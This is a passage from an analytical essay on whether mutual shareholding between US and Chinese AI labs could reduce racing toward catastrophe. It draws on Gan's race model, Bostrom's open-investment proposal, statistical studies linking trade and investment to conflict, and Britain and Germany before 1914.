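In Gan's model, labs are close to building AI better than the best human scientists, and each lab divides its computing power among research, safety work and customers. Putting more into research makes a lab finish sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before each advance. In the main version of the model, an extra month before finishing therefore usually reduces the danger.

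The hurdle is the reduction in hazard that a lab demands before it will accept another month of delay. Hazard here means the chance of catastrophe in a given month, added up over the whole period of development. With a hurdle of 5%, a lab accepts a month's delay only if that lowers the total by at least 0.05. A high hurdle therefore means a lab in a hurry. For N equal labs, Gan derives:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

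The monthly discount rate, r, reflects a preference for earlier profits. The number κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. At Gan's value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3%. Discounting contributes 0.25%. Another 0.5% comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, while the other two bear the rest. The contest for the prize contributes the remaining 7.5%. If a common rule set the same research effort for all three labs, their hurdle would be only 0.25%, because moving together would not change any lab's odds of winning.

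In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The 75% is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and starts the lower case from 25%.

How much of the difference between racing and coordination comes from the contest depends on the order in which one removes the two forces.

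| Assumed chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The order in which the two forces are removed matters because each strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, three times the weight it would otherwise have. Without the contest there is little benefit to magnify, so removing the contest first seems to eliminate nearly all of the difference. Averaging over both orders is fairer, and in the lower case it assigns more than half of the difference to the hazard externality.

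The contest's importance also partly reflects how Gan set up the model. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the contest had to account for any urgency that the other forces did not create. If the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ produces that even split.

### What ideal open publication would do

Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each one published all its capability research immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each lab's research would also speed up every other lab, and the hazard each lab added would grow in proportion to the benefit it received. The labs' hurdle would fall to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule. By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, leaves the hurdle unchanged.

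In practice, labs fall well short of this ideal. They keep some findings private, and even when they publish the rest, any delay gives them a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever American labs published. The Chinese open-weight models that American startups use are finished products, and their developers may already be working on the next ones. Such releases probably narrow the gap between labs, but a lab can still get ahead.

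### A worked example of cross-ownership

Gan does not consider shareholding, so the following new calculation adds it to the two-lab version of the model. Suppose each lab owns a fraction σ of the other, and its managers therefore weight their own lab's payoff by 1 − σ and the rival's by σ.

Finishing a month earlier has three effects on such a lab. It adds hazard that threatens both payoffs, and since the two weights add up to 1, this cost is the same as before. It brings forward only the lab's own profits, so that benefit shrinks to 1 − σ of its former size. It also improves the lab's odds of winning at the rival's expense, which is worth 1 − σ minus σ, or 1 − 2σ. The hurdle becomes:

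hurdle = 2(1 − σ)r + (1 − 2σ)κπ

The table uses Gan's values of 0.25% for r and 7.5% for κ. It sets π at 0.6, the value Gan's assumptions about the size of the prize imply for two labs.

| Each lab's stake in the other | From discounting and the hazard externality | From the contest | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 4.50% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 0.45% | 3.60% | 4.05% |
| 25% | 0.38% | 2.25% | 2.63% |
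| 50% | 0.25% | 0% | 0.25% |
| 10%, with half the prize reaching shareholders | 0.48% | 4.05% | 4.53% |

A 10% stake lowers the hurdle by about a fifth. At 50%, the labs have identical interests, as if they had merged, and the hurdle matches the one under a common rule. The last row covers shares that do not pay in full, perhaps because a government taxes or freezes them. If only a fraction s of the prize reaches shareholders, a stake of σ has the same effect as a fully paid stake of sσ. For example, a 10% stake that pays out half has the same effect as a 5% stake that pays in full.

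These figures measure how impatient a lab is, but not how far it would slow down or how much safer the world would be. Both depend on how much danger each extra month removes at different speeds, so a small change in the hurdle may have a large effect in one setting and none in another.

Rivals at home also weaken the effect. Suppose there are four equal labs, two American and two Chinese, and each American lab exchanges shares with one Chinese lab. Extending the calculation in the same way gives a hurdle of 10.6% without shared ownership and 9.3% with stakes of 10%. Even stakes of 50%, which would fully align each pair's financial interests, leave it at 3.7%, because the two pairs still compete with each other. In Gan's scenario, four labs already put as much computing power into research as they can, so a small fall in their hurdle might not slow them at all.

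The example also assumes that both sides own shares. If only the American lab held a stake, only it would have this reason to slow down, and the Chinese lab might take the lead. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace on its own, the others slow too, but industry-wide risk falls only 27% as much as it would under a common rule.

### When rivals can watch and respond

The labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If their AI gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

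When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, both are stable, so companies in the same circumstances might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. The model does not include shareholding, so companies can hold back without owning shares in each other. The effect of adding shares is therefore a guess, but they may matter most in the middle range, where a modest stake might help persuade each company that the other does not want to race.

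Shares can also give an investor information about a company, especially if they come with a board seat. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. An investor with access to a developer's plans could notice sooner.

But Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in AI Races* explains that companies may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they discover they are close. A board seat at a Chinese lab might therefore reassure an American investor one year and alarm the same investor the next. Decoupling removes this source of information along with the shares, and the models differ on whether that makes a race safer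 or more dangerous.

### Bostrom's proposal for open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes something close to the opposite of financial decoupling. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. In the most detailed version, a single American company would sell shares even to countries the US government considers strategic rivals, perhaps capped at 20% for any one country. The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing an unsafe product.

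Bostrom thinks the present system roughly approximates this model, since investors in many countries can already buy shares in large AI companies. His proposal is therefore partly an argument against moving further from the model, for example by nationalizing AI development in an American "Manhattan Project."

Bostrom tentatively suggests that rivals may be somewhat less willing to run a dangerous race if they can share in the profits and vote at shareholder meetings, because they then have an alternative to hostility. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own projects even if it had invested heavily in American companies and trusted Washington to respect its shares. Investment might only make those projects smaller or less urgent. It could have a larger effect if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous, because a country that stepped back would still own part of the winner.

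Bostrom mainly compares shareholding with the alternatives. He argues that China would have even stronger reasons to compete with a nationalized American project, because that project would offer it no share of the profits. This seems right, but it does not show that shareholding has a large effect.

Much of the proposal concerns expropriation risk. Bostrom suggests that governments promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to seize the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company could also hold some of its intellectual property through overseas subsidiaries and spread its data centers across several countries, so that no government could capture everything. A more drastic measure would give several countries cryptographic keys, and the data centers would keep running only while enough of those countries regularly sent approval. No single country could shut them down, but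 a large group could if Washington broke its promises.

Critics doubt that foreign governments would trust such promises from Washington, particularly under a president who has often treated international agreements as zero-sum. Foreigners still buy many American government bonds, which suggests that they expect Washington to honor ordinary financial obligations. But Washington would be much more tempted to break a promise about a company that controls the world's most powerful technology than to default on a bond. The problem could be worse for a Chinese version of the proposal, because Chinese courts give foreign shareholders weaker protection against the state.

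Other critics object that founders and early investors could become enormously rich from companies whose work may have increased the danger to everyone else. Another concern is that shareholders would press for profits at the expense of safety. Bostrom relies heavily on regulation to prevent that, and notes that if one of several companies refused to build a harmful product, another might build it instead.

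Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project owned by a group of mostly democratic countries, in which the United States would have 52% of the votes and companies could own only non-voting shares. A tenth of the equity would go to countries "in good standing," including countries outside the project that had agreed to stop training frontier models. The project's data centers would have kill switches to guard against an American takeover.

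The important difference between the proposals is what they require of an investor. Bostrom's would let China buy shares in an American lab and keep racing against it, while Forethought's would give shares to a country outside the project only if that country stopped racing. Forethought's plan gives a much stronger reason for restraint, but Beijing would have to give up its own frontier AI for a minority stake in a project that Washington largely controlled.

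### Do owners control the pace?

The worked example assumes that managers act on the stakes, but some companies are designed to keep most shareholders from influencing them. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If the special shares made up a tenth of the company, an investor who owned 10% of it in ordinary shares would be entitled to 10% of the profits but only about 0.1% of the votes.

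Timing is another obstacle. In Gan's main scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month race. Shareholders who vote once a year might have no chance to intervene in that period. Bostrom argues that, in government too, the faster AI advances, the more will depend on the judgment of whoever is already in charge. Shareholders could still influence the race by choosing cautious managers in advance, but they would need to foresee the problem and have enough votes.

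Even owners who controlled the pace might not choose a safe one. The common rule in Gan's model maximizes the labs' combined payoff and ignores losses to everyone else, and cross-ownership can at best lead two labs to follow that rule. A pension fund that owns a small part of the whole economy has more to lose from a catastrophe than a founder whose wealth is all in one lab. Diversified shareholders might therefore want more caution than the model implies, though they rarely have much say.

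### Would the shares survive a crisis?

A stake in a rival reduces the urge to race only if its owner expects to collect when the rival wins. But the rival's government would be most tempted to keep the money at that same moment. Bostrom warns that AGI companies could be more vulnerable to seizure than defense contractors, because they might make far larger profits while employing few people, and voters might blame them for lost jobs.

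Dividends in normal years may therefore be a poor guide to what an investor would collect if a lab it partly owns won the race. Suppose a Chinese lab owns 10% of an American one and is confident of receiving its dividends in a normal year, but expects to collect only a fifth of its share if the American lab wins. If the American lab has the same doubts about its 10% stake in the Chinese lab, each stake has the effect of a 2% stake, and the hurdle falls only from 5% to 4.8%.

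Mutual stakes may not solve this problem. Each government could retaliate by seizing the other's shares, but governments do sometimes seize or freeze foreign property in a conflict despite that risk. The threat of retaliation would be weakest in the case that matters most, when one lab has clearly won. The winning country's shares in the losing lab might then be worth too little for the threat of losing them to deter it.

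Bostrom's stronger safeguards for investors create risks of their own. If foreign governments could jointly shut down an American lab's data centers, they might do it during a war or use the threat to extract concessions. American officials might respond by building a second, secret project that nobody else could turn off. Keeping copies of a model in several countries would also make it harder for one government to seize but easier for spies to steal.

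### Can shares divide military power?

Shareholders can easily divide a company's profits, but not the military advantage its AI gives a country. If AI helped the United States find every Chinese submarine, a Chinese fund with 20% of the company responsible would receive dividends, and the submarines would be just as exposed. China could try to spend the dividends on defense. But Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country's government might refuse to sell its best AI abroad, in which case China could not buy back the security it had lost.

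*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race between two states in which three things influence how far they cut corners: their enmity, their relative knowledge, and how much performance they must give up for safety. Much of the enmity between states may come from fear of domination, and shares can reduce only the part that concerns money. If half of the prize were military and shareholders expected half of the rest to be seized, a 10% stake would have the effect of a 2.5% stake, and the hurdle would be about 4.8%.

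Personal wealth could offer a partial way around this. Bostrom suggests that if politicians and business leaders in rival countries owned shares, they would have a private reason to oppose hostile policies. That might work where such people influence decisions about AI. It could also backfire, since an official with a fortune in a foreign AI company would be easy to accuse of disloyalty.

The military part of the problem may depend more on inspection than on ownership. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development, assuming that each cares about its strategic position as well as catastrophe. A pause can benefit both because neither loses ground, but each is tempted to advance in secret. As computing power grows, the time the weaker country would need to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. In the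 main example, the agreement can last almost 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, without either country owning shares in the other.

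## Statistical studies of trade, investment and conflict between states

Most statistical studies find that countries with more trade or investment between them have fewer military disputes. The evidence is stronger for trade than for investment, and it concerns whole economies rather than single industries. Very few studies examine whether economic ties affect spending on weapons, which would be a closer parallel to an AI race than military disputes are.

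### Pairs of countries, year by year

In the usual design, each observation is one pair of countries in one year, such as France and Germany in 1970. Researchers record whether a militarized dispute, which may be only a threat of force, began that year. They then test whether disputes were rarer in pairs with closer economic ties, after adjusting for other influences such as shared borders, alliances and the balance of military power. Gartzke and colleagues had 20,990 observations from 1951 to 1985, and new disputes began in 622 of them, or about 3%.

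Two countries rarely depend on each other equally, so many studies measure the trade between them as a share of each economy and use the lower figure. If that trade is worth 10% of one economy and 0.5% of the other, the pair scores 0.5%. The reasoning is that the less dependent country has less to lose and is freer to start a conflict.

The main weakness of this design is reverse causation. Companies avoid investing where they expect conflict. If investors foresee a border clash and sell their factories two years beforehand, the data will show low investment followed by fighting, even though the sale did not cause the clash. Many researchers compare disputes with the previous year's trade or investment, but that does not help when investors look further ahead. Friendly relations can also produce both trade and peace without either causing the other.

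### The dispute over trade

The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in the 1990s that trade made disputes less likely in the decades after 1950. They measured trade between two countries as a share of each one's economy. Barbieri, using 14,341 observations from 1870 to 1938, found instead that extensive dependence went with more disputes, whether or not it was mutual, though low to moderate dependence went with fewer. In the same data, economic ties had no apparent effect on whether countries went to war.

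Barbieri based her measure of dependence on the share of a country's total trade that went to one partner, while Oneal and Russett based theirs on the size of that trade relative to the country's economy. A country that trades very little, but does 80% of its trade with one neighbor, looks highly dependent by Barbieri's measure and hardly dependent by Oneal and Russett's. Gartzke and colleagues suspected that this difference explained Barbieri's result.

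Oneal and Russett replied that trade was associated with more conflict only among pairs of states that were not "politically relevant." A relevant pair shares a border or includes a major power, so the United States and China would qualify but Peru and Greece would not. If they are right, Barbieri's finding has little bearing on the United States and China. But their own evidence comes mostly from the Cold War, and China did not accept foreign investment for most of that period.

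Their result was also fragile. Gartzke and colleagues reran a version of the analysis that counted only the start of each dispute and allowed for how long each pair of states had been at peace. Trade was still estimated to reduce conflict, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### A bargain over $100

Gartzke and colleagues also argued that the opportunity-cost mechanism fails in most disputes. In their example, countries A and B both want the same $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each pays $20 for the war. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each country more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so they should settle.

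Two states, A and B, may fail to settle because neither knows what war would cost the other. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. B will say its cost is low whether or not that is true, and A cannot tell if B is lying. A offers B $30. B accepts if war would cost it at least $20 and fights otherwise, so the chance of a fight is 50%.

Now suppose that the countries trade, and that each would lose $10 of benefits if they fought. Gartzke and colleagues argue that A knows B would lose this $10 and cuts its offer by the same amount, from $30 to $20. If B accepts, it gets $20 and keeps the $10 benefit. That makes $30 as before, so the chance of a fight is still 50%.

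They allow an exception for minor disputes. If war would cost B between $50 and $90, B would rather give up the whole $100 than fight for it. Economic losses could therefore prevent a quarrel over fishing rights, but they would rarely be large enough to settle a contest over something as valuable as leadership in AI.

However, the argument depends on A making an offer suited to the average opponent, and A can do better. Offering $30 earns A $50 on average, while offering $40 earns it $52.50 because B then accepts three times out of four. The table shows the example recalculated with the offer that earns A the most.

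| Who would lose $10 of benefits in a war | A's best offer to B | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40 | 25% |
| B only | $35 | 12.5% |
| Both | $40 | 0% |

When only B has something to lose, A demands more, but this takes away only half of the benefit. When both have something to lose, A is unwilling to risk a refusal, so it does not raise its demand. The opportunity-cost mechanism can therefore reduce conflict even when both sides bargain as hard as they can, and it works better when the ties run in both directions. American ownership of Chinese AI companies with little Chinese ownership in return is closer to the one-sided case, where the mechanism is weaker.

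### Signals that the data do not record

Gartzke and colleagues prefer the signalling mechanism, in which B can break off the economic tie before A makes its demand. If B is not ready to fight, it will want to keep the $10. If it is ready to fight, it expects to lose the $10 anyway, so it gives up less by breaking the tie first. When B does this, A concludes that B is serious and makes a better offer. The countries then settle, but they lose some trade. A standing ban on investment breaks the tie in advance, when there may be no particular demand to settle, so breaking it can no longer serve as a signal when a demand does arise.

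The statistics cannot test this mechanism directly. The standard data on disputes record the most hostile act on each side, while most economic signals happen before anyone threatens force. Gartzke and colleagues therefore checked only whether countries with more to sacrifice had fewer disputes. They treated such a pattern as evidence for signalling because they believed opportunity costs would have no effect. If opportunity costs do reduce conflict, as in the table, the same pattern fits both explanations. The case studies in *Observing the capitalist peace* are better for distinguishing the two, because historians can look for the signals themselves.

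Polachek, Seiglie and Xiang argue in *Globalization and International Conflict* that the two mechanisms are complements. They reason that a government can signal only by giving up something valuable, so signalling also requires gains from trade or investment. Which mechanism is at work therefore matters less for AI policy, since removing the investments would weaken both.

### Openness to foreign capital

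Gartzke and colleagues used two measures of financial ties. One counts how many of eight kinds of restriction a government places on foreign payments and capital, such as limits on moving money abroad. The other is foreign direct investment as a share of the economy. They also recorded whether two countries tied their currencies to the same foreign currency or belonged to the European Monetary System.

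The table shows the estimated chance that a dispute would begin in a given year between two neighboring countries that were otherwise average. A "typical step" is one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries differ.

| Change from the average pair | Yearly chance of a new dispute | Share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05% | 100% |
| Shared currency arrangement | 0.54% | 51% |
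| Capital openness and direct investment each rise by a typical step | 0.28% | 27% |
| All of these, and trade also rises by a typical step | 0.13% | 12% |

These are large effects, but only 2,133 of the 20,990 observations had all the necessary data. In that small sample, the effect of a shared currency arrangement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate for direct investment was more robust, and held up when Gartzke and colleagues adjusted for how similarly two countries voted at the United Nations, a rough measure of whether they were already friendly. Fixing the value of one country's currency to the other's was associated with more disputes. Gartzke and colleagues suspected that this reflected resentment in former colonies and other dependent countries.

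Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) argues that open capital markets, economic development and shared foreign policy interests explain much of the peace usually credited to democracy.

The most serious problem for the AI question is that the investment measure covers each country's dealings with the whole world. Polachek and colleagues give the example of the United States, which might invest $30 billion in England and almost nothing in Cuba. The measure gives the United States the same score in both pairs. The results suggest that countries open to foreign capital fight less, but they do not show that owning assets in a particular rival makes conflict with that rival less likely.

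### Direct investment in a particular country

Polachek and colleagues avoided this problem by using data on investment between particular countries from 1990 to 2000. The data covered 53 countries, mostly rich ones and their partners. That decade had too few military disputes to study, so they used news agency reports of about 450,000 events between countries. They scored each event on a standard scale from −10 for the most hostile to 8.3 for the most cooperative. For each pair of countries in each year, they calculated net conflict, the amount by which conflict exceeded cooperation.

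To deal with reverse causation, the study estimated two equations together, one for the effect of investment on conflict and one for the reverse. A 10% increase in direct investment reduced net conflict by 3.3%, while a 10% reduction in net conflict raised investment by 9.8%. The effect of conflict on investment was therefore about three times as large as the effect of investment on conflict, which is the one that matters for the commercial peace.

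Separating the two effects required some doubtful assumptions. The equations treat a shared border as affecting conflict but not investment, although companies often invest in neighboring countries. They also treat school enrollment as affecting investment but not conflict. If these assumptions are wrong, the 3.3% could be too high or too low. Net conflict is also conflict minus cooperation, so it can fall when two governments sign more agreements, even if they threaten each other just as often.

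The study also leaves out most of the holdings at issue in AI. Direct investment generally means owning at least 10% of a foreign business, which excludes index fund holdings and many venture stakes. The data record new investment each year rather than the total already owned. If an American fund bought 15% of a Chinese company in 2015 and kept it, the purchase would count only in 2015. Polachek and colleagues leave the effect of smaller, more easily sold holdings to future research, but suspect that governments would do less to protect them.

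### Cheaper flights as a natural experiment

Changes in transport offer a better way to separate cause from effect. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* uses the large fall in the price of air freight relative to shipping between 1962 and 2014. This helped some pairs of countries far more than others, for reasons that had little to do with their politics. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq, for example, is about 14,000 kilometers, while the direct air route is less than 3,000, according to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the same researchers co-wrote. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheaper flights changed little for them. If conflict fell more in pairs like Lithuania and Iraq, trade is a likely cause.

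The study estimates that doubling trade in this way lowers the chance of military conflict by about 30%. A separate test gave a similar result. It used a change in 1985, when the Soviet Union opened its airspace to more foreign flights, which suddenly shortened routes between Western Europe and East Asia and increased trade between them.

This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison between pairs of states that trade a lot and pairs that trade little. But cheaper flights also brought tourists, students and diplomats, who might have improved relations even if trade had not grown. Wesseler (2024) also uses air and sea distances and finds that economic dependence goes with fewer disputes, fewer sanctions and closer political alignment. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies would overstate the effect of trade if travel were partly responsible.

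More trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as threatening competitors, as measured by a dataset on strategic rivalries. This result bears more directly on the motives behind an AI race, because a government that sees less of a threat has less reason to hurry its companies. It is still an assumption that the companies would then test their systems for longer.

### Democracies and authoritarian states

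*Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) reports a less hopeful result for the United States and China. The study covers disputes from 1976 to 2014 and compares each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between pairs, such as distance. It also adjusts for anything that affected one country's relations with all others in a given year, such as a recession or a change of government.

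Doubling trade between two democracies lowered the chance of a dispute by at most 0.05 percentage points. Only about 0.44% of the pairs of countries in Ito's summary of the data had a dispute in a given year, so that reduction is roughly a tenth of the average risk, much less than the 30% from the study of air routes.

Compared with the effect for two democracies, Ito's estimates imply an effect about a quarter as large for a democracy and an authoritarian state, such as the United States and China, and no clear effect for two authoritarian states. Ito's explanation is that voters can punish an elected government for fighting an important trading partner, while the Chinese Communist Party does not have to win elections. But Polachek and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments also protect prosperity, because poorer citizens are more likely to revolt.

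The air-route study seems to contradict this, since the countries where trade reduced the risk of conflict most included China and Myanmar. The two findings may be compatible, because China's trade grew enormously. The total effect could therefore be large even if each increase in trade reduced the risk less than it would between democracies.

Ito's method is weaker at establishing cause and effect. Ito tried to reproduce a 2008 study by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, which used tariff preferences for poor countries to isolate the effect of trade. Some of the data on those preferences contained impossible values, and the method no longer worked once Ito corrected them. Ito instead compared disputes with trade in earlier years. Ito also wanted to include direct investment but could not get country-by-country figures for China and Russia, so the investment evidence does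 not cover the US and China, the pair most relevant to AI decoupling.

### Military spending

Studies of military spending could be more informative about racing than studies of disputes, but there are few of them. *Arming in the global economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2020) presents a model in which the effect of trade on military spending depends on the trading partner. When two adversaries start trading with each other, their total military spending falls, though one of them may spend more. When they trade only with a friendly third country, both spend more on arms.

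Garfinkel and colleagues found some support for this, which they describe as suggestive, in data from around the end of the Cold War. Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, since a nationalist government may both buy more weapons and restrict trade.

If investment worked the same way, the effect of withdrawing it would also depend on where the money went next. American investors who leave Chinese AI companies might put their money into data centers in friendly countries. The model would then predict more competition, both because the United States and China had lost a tie and because the United States had gained one elsewhere. Even then, a faster build-up would not necessarily mean less safety work.

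### The United States and China

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply the commercial peace to the United States and China with a model based on their trade. When a dispute arises, each government weighs the consumption its country would lose in a war, and the country with more to lose makes a concession to avoid fighting. In the model, China was making concessions worth about 0.2% of American consumption in the mid-1990s, but these had disappeared by 2015 because the United States had come to depend more on China.

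In Mayer and colleagues' model, American tariffs on Chinese goods reduce what the United States would lose in a war, which improves its bargaining position. They also give both countries less reason to compromise, which makes war more likely. The best tariff for the United States would be 13% if it ignored the danger of war, but it falls to 8% when that danger is included. It returns to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully drops below 60%.

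The restraint argument and the coercion argument can therefore both be right about the same tie. In this model, the loss of restraint is the larger effect of cutting the tie when relations are fairly safe, while escaping the other side's leverage matters more when war is already likely. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what a war would destroy, and the model covers trade rather than shareholding.

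The effect of trade and investment on conflict also depends on the industry. *Microchips and sneakers* finds that the peaceful effect of trade can fade when the weaker country becomes better able to turn its gains into power. American investment in a Chinese AI company could strengthen China's armed forces in a way that investment in a shoe factory would not, so AI investment may reduce the risk of conflict less than investment does on average.

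AI shareholdings are also a small part of the economic ties between the two countries. Suppose they make up 1% of those ties, and a dollar of shares reduces conflict as much as a dollar of trade. If doubling trade cuts the risk of a dispute by 30%, removing that 1% would raise the risk by about half a percent, so a 20% chance would become about 20.1%. In Polachek and colleagues' estimates, a dollar of direct investment reduced net conflict five times as much as a dollar of trade. Even at that rate, the chance would rise only to about 20.5%.

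A change that small could hardly alter how fast either country develops AI. If shareholdings affect racing much, they probably do so through what owners and managers do inside the companies rather than by lowering the risk of conflict between the two governments.

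## Historical rivalries between financially connected powers

Financial ties have sometimes restrained rivals and sometimes driven them to arm, and before the First World War they did both. Historians can check letters, minutes and newspapers for signs that leaders worried about markets or feared being cut off. But none of the cases below involves companies racing to build a dangerous technology, and there are too few cases to show how often either effect occurs.

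### Six cases chosen to show market signals

In *Observing the capitalist peace*, the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Nina Kelsey tested the signalling mechanism in cases where signalling through markets was most likely to have happened and left traces. They used a formal procedure to choose the cases. If signals are hard to find even in these cases, they are probably rare elsewhere.

Dafoe and Kelsey searched press reports, government documents and other sources for evidence that market losses had convinced an opponent of a government's resolve. A falling stock market can do this only if the opponent notices it and takes the government's willingness to bear the losses as a sign of resolve.

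They concluded that such signals may play a part in major conflicts but probably explain little of the link between open capital markets and peace. This weakens the signalling argument for keeping American money in Chinese AI companies, but not the opportunity-cost mechanism, which only requires leaders to care about their own country's losses. However, the evidence covers only six cases, and officials do not always record why they believed a threat.

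### Angell's argument and the Admiralty's plan

Britain and Germany before 1914 are the best-known example of rivals with close economic ties. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that advanced economies depended on each other so heavily that a war between them would be irrational. Even if he was right that war would be unprofitable, leaders could still start one by mistake or for other reasons.

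The ties were extensive. Foreign trade was equal to 38% of Germany's national product and 52% of Britain's, according to figures that Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, cite. Foreigners also owned businesses in strategic industries. In Russia, six German factories made 80% of the country's chemicals, as the journalist Duncan Weldon notes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*

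Between Britain and Germany, however, the most important financial tie was probably the trading system centred on London, rather than shareholding. British ships carried most of the world's seaborne cargo, and the credit, insurance and telegraph networks behind that trade converged on London. London was what is now called a chokepoint, because Britain could cut Germany off from this system and keep using it, while Germany could not do the same to Britain.

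The historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, planned to exploit this position (discussed in Epstein, Brobst and colleagues, 2014, *Roundtable Review*). Its planners accepted Angell's premise that disruption would be ruinous, but concluded that Britain could use it to win a war quickly. A financial panic in 1907 had shown how fast a shock could spread. In December 1912, a committee under Prime Minister Herbert Asquith endorsed the plan, and the government later authorized the Admiralty to begin parts of it as soon as war broke out.

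Britain started this economic warfare in August 1914 but began to scale it back within weeks. Bankers and shippers who could profit from selling to Germany lobbied to relax it. The United States also objected, because southern farmers suddenly had no ships to take their cotton to Europe and might default on their debts. Britain fell back on a more traditional blockade. Other historians dispute Lambert's account, and one has argued that his evidence cannot support the claim that Britain expected a quick victory through economic warfare.

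David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury at the time, later recalled that leading London financiers had also urged the government to stay out of the war. They failed, but by Lambert's account bankers then helped to weaken Britain's economic warfare. This gives some reason to doubt the theory that investors restrain governments, since people with money at stake may have too little influence to stop a conflict but enough to protect their own business once it begins.

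### The Morocco crisis and the build-up that followed

The 1911 standoff between France and Germany over Morocco offers clearer evidence of how financial pressure affected a rival. During the standoff, French investors pulled their money out of Germany. According to Weldon's review of a book by the historian William Mulligan, the strain on German markets forced Berlin to back down. Germany then expanded its army, partly in response.

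The first half of this story fits the opportunity-cost mechanism, since Germany gave way when the confrontation became too expensive, but not the signalling mechanism, in which Germany would have accepted the losses to prove its resolve. The second half fits the argument that financial ties encourage coercion and lead the vulnerable side to arm itself.

*The Fraying Bonds of Peace* (Mulligan, 2026) finds that commercial and financial ties discouraged Europe's great powers from risking a major war for four decades, but also gave governments new ways to put pressure on each other. Britain and France were much better at using them. Between autumn 1911 and spring 1914, leaders in Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia turned to military force to make up for their economic weakness, and other states responded with military measures. None of these leaders wanted a general war. *Rethinking Power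 Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914* (Mulligan and Levy) similarly argues that growing interdependence could both support peace and make a general war more likely after 1911.

The withdrawal of French money from Germany is the best historical support for the coercion argument, because the result was an arms build-up rather than only a war. It also links financial vulnerability to competition, a link for which the evidence from modern AI policy is mostly about chips. However, Germany expanded its army after the money had left, so the episode could mean either that financial ties are dangerous because a rival can withdraw them, or that withdrawing them provokes the build-up. If the second is true, an American ban on investment might itself lead Beijing to speed up AI development.

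Foreign money could also pay for an arms race. French governments steered capital toward building up the armies of Russia and Serbia, Weldon writes.

### Where the war began

People often take the outbreak of war in 1914 as proof that commerce does not keep the peace. McDonald writes in *The Invisible Hand of Peace* that globalization apparently failed "its most crucial test." Gartzke and Lupu disagree, pointing out that the fighting began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had weaker ties to the world economy than their main allies, Germany and Russia.

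One study divides the European powers into two groups by how closely their economies were connected. In 1913, Britain, France, Germany and Russia, the highly connected group, each did an average of about 10% of their trade with each of the others. The average among the less connected eastern powers was 5%, and the value of that trade was much smaller. From 1871 to 1913, the highly connected powers generally settled their crises with each other peacefully, while crises among the less connected powers often led to war. In 1914, alliances drew the highly connected powers into a war that had started outside their group.

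The comparison is useful because it includes crises that ended peacefully. But the two groups differed in more than trade. The Ottoman Empire was losing territory in the Balkans and new states there were fighting over it, so war would have been more likely in the region even with heavy trade. Russia and Germany also went to war in 1914, though Germany had accounted for 45% of Russia's trade the year before.

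If Gartzke and Lupu are right, economic ties can restrain two rivals yet fail to protect them, because a third party without such ties can start a conflict that draws them in. Similarly, an AI developer with no foreign shareholders could release a system early and force its more cautious competitors to follow.

Gartzke and Lupu also discuss work by Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney on trade barriers, a subject closer to decoupling. McDonald and Sweeney found that countries with lower barriers were less prone to conflict between 1865 and 1914, and that Germany and Russia had raised tariffs against each other before the First World War. Gartzke and Lupu prefer to study trade itself because they suspect that trade barriers are closely tied to the forces that push states toward war. The same doubt applies to investment bans, which governments may impose because relations are already getting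 worse.

### Arms makers with shared owners

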